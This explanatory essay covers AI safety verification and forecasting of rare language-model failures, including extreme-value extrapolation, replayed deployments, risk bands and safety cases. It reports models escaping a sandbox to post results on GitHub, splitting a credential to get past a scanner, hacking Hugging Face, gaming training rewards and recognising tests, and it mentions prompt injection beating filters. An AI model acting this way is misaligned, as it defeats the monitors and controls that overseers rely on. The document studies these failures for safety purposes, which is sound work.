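Another option is to prove properties of the neural network itself. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Once it is clear which case applies to each unit, a verification tool only has to do simple arithmetic. Otherwise it may have to try both cases for each undecided unit, and 300 such units give 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Practical tools therefore use over-approximations and try both cases only for the units where it matters.

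In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks of 300 units each, built for a drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. They proved, for example, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. By 2022, an annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

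The properties proved for larger networks are usually weaker. For small networks that control a machine, tools can sometimes prove that the machine stays within a safe region. A typical proof about an image classifier shows only that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture alters the label. It does not show that the network recognises pedestrians, because nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

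Omohundro does not expect these methods to be practical for large language models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. He and Ammann would leave such a model unverified and check its outputs instead.

A neural network can also help to produce a proof. The proof that Lorenz's model stays within bounds relied on a quantity D that always falls when it is above a certain value. Finding such a quantity for a complicated system is hard, but researchers can train a small network to compute one. A verifier then checks whether the quantity has the required property everywhere, and researchers use any counterexample in the next round of training. A person no longer has to find the quantity, but the proof still depends on the equations that describe the system.

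### AI-written proofs and the Safeguarded AI programme

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was a major obstacle. Researchers spent about 20 person-years proving that seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification. A US defence programme later used seL4 in a helicopter, where it withstood repeated attacks by expert hackers.

AI has changed how much work formal verification takes. In September 2025, Tegmark and several colleagues published a test in which language models had to write programs and prove that the programs met formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automatic checking, but only 27% in Lean, where proofs require more detail. Most of the tasks were small. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library,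 in Lean. Claude also proved that, up to a size limit, decompressing a compressed file returns the original.

These advances changed the plans of Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper. It set out to show that AI could work in critical industries behind a verifier. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems because he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. His preferred demonstration became a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

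Ammann then took over the programme. Her May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work to tools for modelling and proof. The plan starts with cybersecurity and treats international agreement on verifiers for powerful AI as less likely than before. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in everyday use are correct, including code on Android phones. The programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027, has moved towards software, where Dickson agreed that proofs work. The broader world models are still a research aim.

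Making proofs easier to write removes the obstacle that made verified software rare, but it does not ensure that the specification is right. Claude proved that decompressing a file compressed by zlib returns the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy this property. A developer who wanted smaller files would have to add that requirement. An AI system rewarded only for valid proofs could exploit such gaps, although Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests because a proof has to cover every case. AI can help find the gaps by generating examples for which two possible specifications give different results, but a person still has to decide which specification is correct.

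Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and her programme is developing tools to help people check them. For software, much of this checking involves reading and discussion, but assumptions about the physical world also require measurements. AI might soon prove within hours that a DNA synthesis machine's program makes only sequences on an approved list, but biologists would still need experiments to decide which sequences belong on it.

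## Estimating rare failures of deployed language models

Nobody has a specification that separates every harmful chatbot answer from every harmless one, so developers can't prove in advance that a chatbot will do no harm. Instead, they test it on a sample of prompts and use the results to estimate how often it will fail after release.

These forecasts are difficult mainly because the tests are much smaller than the use that follows, and because people and models can behave differently and tasks can change once the tests are over. Undecidability and chaos matter less. Researchers can extrapolate from small tests, often to within a factor of ten. But they have checked such forecasts only for fairly common failures or for simulated deployments of up to 500,000 prompts, and the probability of a disaster is still a matter of judgement.

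### What 10,000 clean tests leave open

Suppose a model answers 10,000 test prompts without a harmful answer, and then answers a billion prompts from the public. By the 3/n rule used for flight software, the tests rule out only failure rates above 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the model would give the public 300,000 harmful answers.

| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests reveal no failure | Expected failures in a billion answers |
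|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.999% | 1 |

A clean result is strong evidence against the first row but hardly distinguishes between the last three. To show that the rate is below 1 in a billion, the developer would need 3 billion clean tests, more than the number of answers in the deployment itself. A billion answers is not a large number, since deployed models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

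Whether 10,000 failures are tolerable depends on what they are. A company might accept that many rude replies, but a single set of working instructions for a chemical weapon could be catastrophic.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test normally records whether one answer to each prompt was harmful. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the harmful behaviour. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the model might refuse 9,999 times and comply once, so a single answer would almost certainly look safe.

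In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method forecasts how high these will be:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of test prompts that score at least as high. With 1,000 prompts, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
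4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score that only one prompt in n should reach. Setting S = 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other rare events. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is a good approximation.

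Suppose 1,000 test prompts give a = −3.32 and b = −14.3. The first two rows of the table lie within the range of the ten fitted scores, and the others are extrapolations.

| Number of prompts | Score of the riskiest prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | −0.14 | 1 in 3 |

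Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would probably reveal no failures. But the developer can use the line to predict that, among 100,000 users, someone is likely to find a prompt that causes a failure one time in ten.

Small failure probabilities can also add up across many prompts. If a million prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

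### How accurate the extrapolation was

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to obtain instructions for making it. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

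They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are averages on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Average error, line through the ten highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |
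| Share of prompts above a danger threshold, from 1,000 prompts | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |

The first row shows that the line's errors could be very large. But the line underestimated the highest probability in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether any prompt would elicit that information more than half the time. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions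 that offered a model the chance to gain power or avoid being shut down, though a model's choice may not match what it would do in a real task.

The deployments in these tests were at most 1,000 times larger than the samples, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but checking this would require generating billions of prompts. The line also depends on only ten points, so an unusual prompt among them can shift the whole forecast.

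### Replaying real conversations

Prompts written for a test may not resemble what people will ask. OpenAI has therefore begun to replay real conversations as part of its safety reviews, as it announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The details are in a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

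1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to count each type of misbehaviour in the replies. These rates are the forecast.
4. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The researchers applied this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For three of the releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused problems before, were right in 7 of the 13.

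Overall, replaying did about as well as assuming that nothing would change, which takes much less work. For the GPT-5.4 model, replaying was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, because many rates hardly moved. It had a clearer advantage in the 11 categories where rates did change, and was more accurate in 8 of them.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting "calculator hacking", a way of earning credit in training without doing the task as intended. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 20 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently in the replay. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

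The researchers designed the study to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 0.003% of replies. A failure just below that threshold would occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies. The method therefore suits common misbehaviour, and the researchers still rely on deliberately difficult tests for rare dangers.

### Users who search for failures

Both methods treat prompts as if they came from a fixed source. But someone who wants to make a poison will reword a refused prompt and try again. Even without rewording, a prompt that works one time in 100 has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 tries.

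Tests that were accurate when the developer ran them can also become outdated as attackers learn from each other. Suppose a trick for bypassing a model's safeguards works 5% of the time, and 1 in 10,000 prompts uses it. A random sample of 10,000 test prompts would contain about one such prompt and would probably reveal no failure. In a billion prompts, the trick would succeed 5,000 times. If it then spread online until 1 in 100 prompts used it, there would be 500,000 failures, more than the maximum of 300,000 suggested by a test with no failures.

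Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, but one of their experiments indicates how much the attacker matters. When two models wrote prompts against the same target, the riskiest prompts from the stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were more dangerous than those from the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the danger rose faster with the number of prompts. A line fitted to data from unskilled attackers would therefore underestimate the risk from skilled ones.

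Filters that block suspicious prompts may not make forecasts of rare failures reliable again. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 experiment that tested filters against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. The filters did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated the context.

### Models that recognise tests

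A model may also change its behaviour because it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of the 10,000 test prompts and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 1,000 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The 3/n rule now allows a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or 3 million failures in a billion answers, ten times as many as before. If the model recognises every test, a clean result provides no evidence about real use. Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts doesn't help, because its changed behaviour would lower those scores too.

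Williams and colleagues measured how often models judged that they were being evaluated. The rate was about the same for replayed and real conversations, but far higher for traditional tests. This is one of the best arguments for replaying conversations, though realistic replays are harder to make when a model uses tools.

The direction of the error is also uncertain. Training on texts about evaluations may make models look safer than they are, but OpenAI found the opposite in one case, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (December 2026). Models that did more "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. A developer therefore can't forecast failure rates just by multiplying every measured rate by a safety factor.

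### Agents that work for hours or days

An agent that works through a long task has many chances to go wrong. If it takes an unauthorised action once in 10,000 steps, a test of single steps will usually miss the problem, but a task of 5,000 steps has a 39% chance of including at least one. This assumes that steps are independent, but in practice one bad decision can lead to others, and OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long tasks.

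OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told a model built for long tasks to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the instructions for its benchmark called for posting them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

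In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together while the program ran. A monitor that checked each step separately could have approved every one. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier tasks to test the new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. But the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, which OpenAI attributes to randomness and an imperfect reconstruction of the environment. The model chooses its words partly at random, which is enough to explain why its behaviour varies, although small differences early in a task can also change what an agent does later, much as in a chaotic system.

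Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes an agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but continued, partly because other agents were doing the same. A failure rate measured by testing agents one at a time would not include this effect.

### Probabilistic risk assessment in bands

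Since measured rates cover only part of the danger, some analysts have turned to the methods of the nuclear industry. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that a reactor's fault trees do not carry over directly because analysts cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power system into generators, cables and switches. The network may also fail in new ways, and its developers may change it every few months.

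Their version has three main parts:

- Assessors look for hazards by going through a standard list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and the areas of life it could affect.
- For each hazard, they trace the steps from the system to harm in society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
- They place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

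Giving the probability of each step as a range makes the uncertainty visible, and it grows quickly as steps are combined. If a harmful outcome requires three steps, and assessors put the probability of each, given the ones before, between 1% and 10%, the probability of the outcome is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Reactor analysts can narrow such ranges with decades of data on pumps and valves, but assessors of a new AI capability may have only a few tests and their own judgement.

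Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend leaving a generous margin for dangers nobody has thought of, much like Kaplan and Garrick's category "other". The method can expose gaps in an assessment and makes its assumptions easier for others to challenge. But assigning a guess to a band does not make it a measurement, and the report card is only as reliable as the estimates that go into it.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

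A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear companies have long written them. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

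These guidelines cover only training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they call for developers to track how often a model recognises tests and to set a level at which the work must stop. They also call for unalterable records of agents' actions.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach to a model's whole life. A model moves from isolated research environments to use by OpenAI's staff and then to the public, with a safety review required before each move. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Later, when the model has wider access, its own alignment and other controls matter more. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may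 review their decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Such an order might be needed in a case like the one the article reports from 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The 35-second figure is useful, but the risk also depends on how often a monitor would notice the problem and how much damage the model could do before it was stopped. Multiplying the failure rates of the separate safeguards would underestimate the overall failure rate if one weakness, such as a model's ability to deceive both its testers and its monitors, could defeat several of them.

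Outside assessors are now examining parts of the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), describes a four-month project by the safety organisation Apollo Research to test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, developers could detect it.

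The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of observed attempts is weak evidence if nobody could have seen them. The second has the same problems as any other clean test, since the sample may be too small and the model may recognize that it is being tested. The four claims break a vague question into parts that people can investigate, but confirming them all could still leave the probability of harm unknown. As with the collider report, there is some chance that even a convincing argument is flawed.

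A developer can still make some decisions without that probability. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor and more often went beyond what they had authorised. For that decision, OpenAI only had to establish that the new model was worse than the old one. Deciding that a model is safe enough is harder, because someone has to choose how much risk to accept.

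### How well experts have forecast AI

Where developers and governments lack measurements, they depend on expert judgement. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

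| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
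| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but he was still too cautious. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He attributes some of his errors to assuming that a recent acceleration would partly fade. His comparison is informal, and he chose the questions and scored his own answers, but his errors on capabilities are too large and consistent to be explained by those choices.

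The record of forecasting test scores doesn't directly show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust, or that every danger will come sooner. A test score has a date and a number, so forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Catastrophes are rare, so it takes many years without one to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 10%. Ten years without one would have a probability of about 90% if the first expert is right and 35% if the second is. That favours the first by only about 2.6 to 1, so someone who began with strong reasons to trust the second could reasonably continue to do so.

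Forecasts of harm are also usually conditional. A company wants to know what will happen if it releases a model with certain safeguards and what will happen if it waits, but it will see the result of only one choice. If a warning leads it to add a safeguard and no accident follows, nobody can be sure whether the warning was wrong or the safeguard worked. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on conventional questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among those to which researchers still have to find out how well that success carries over.

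Todd's own comparison includes an example of AI capabilities growing without a similarly large effect on the economy. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, even though most of them badly underestimated what it would be able to do.
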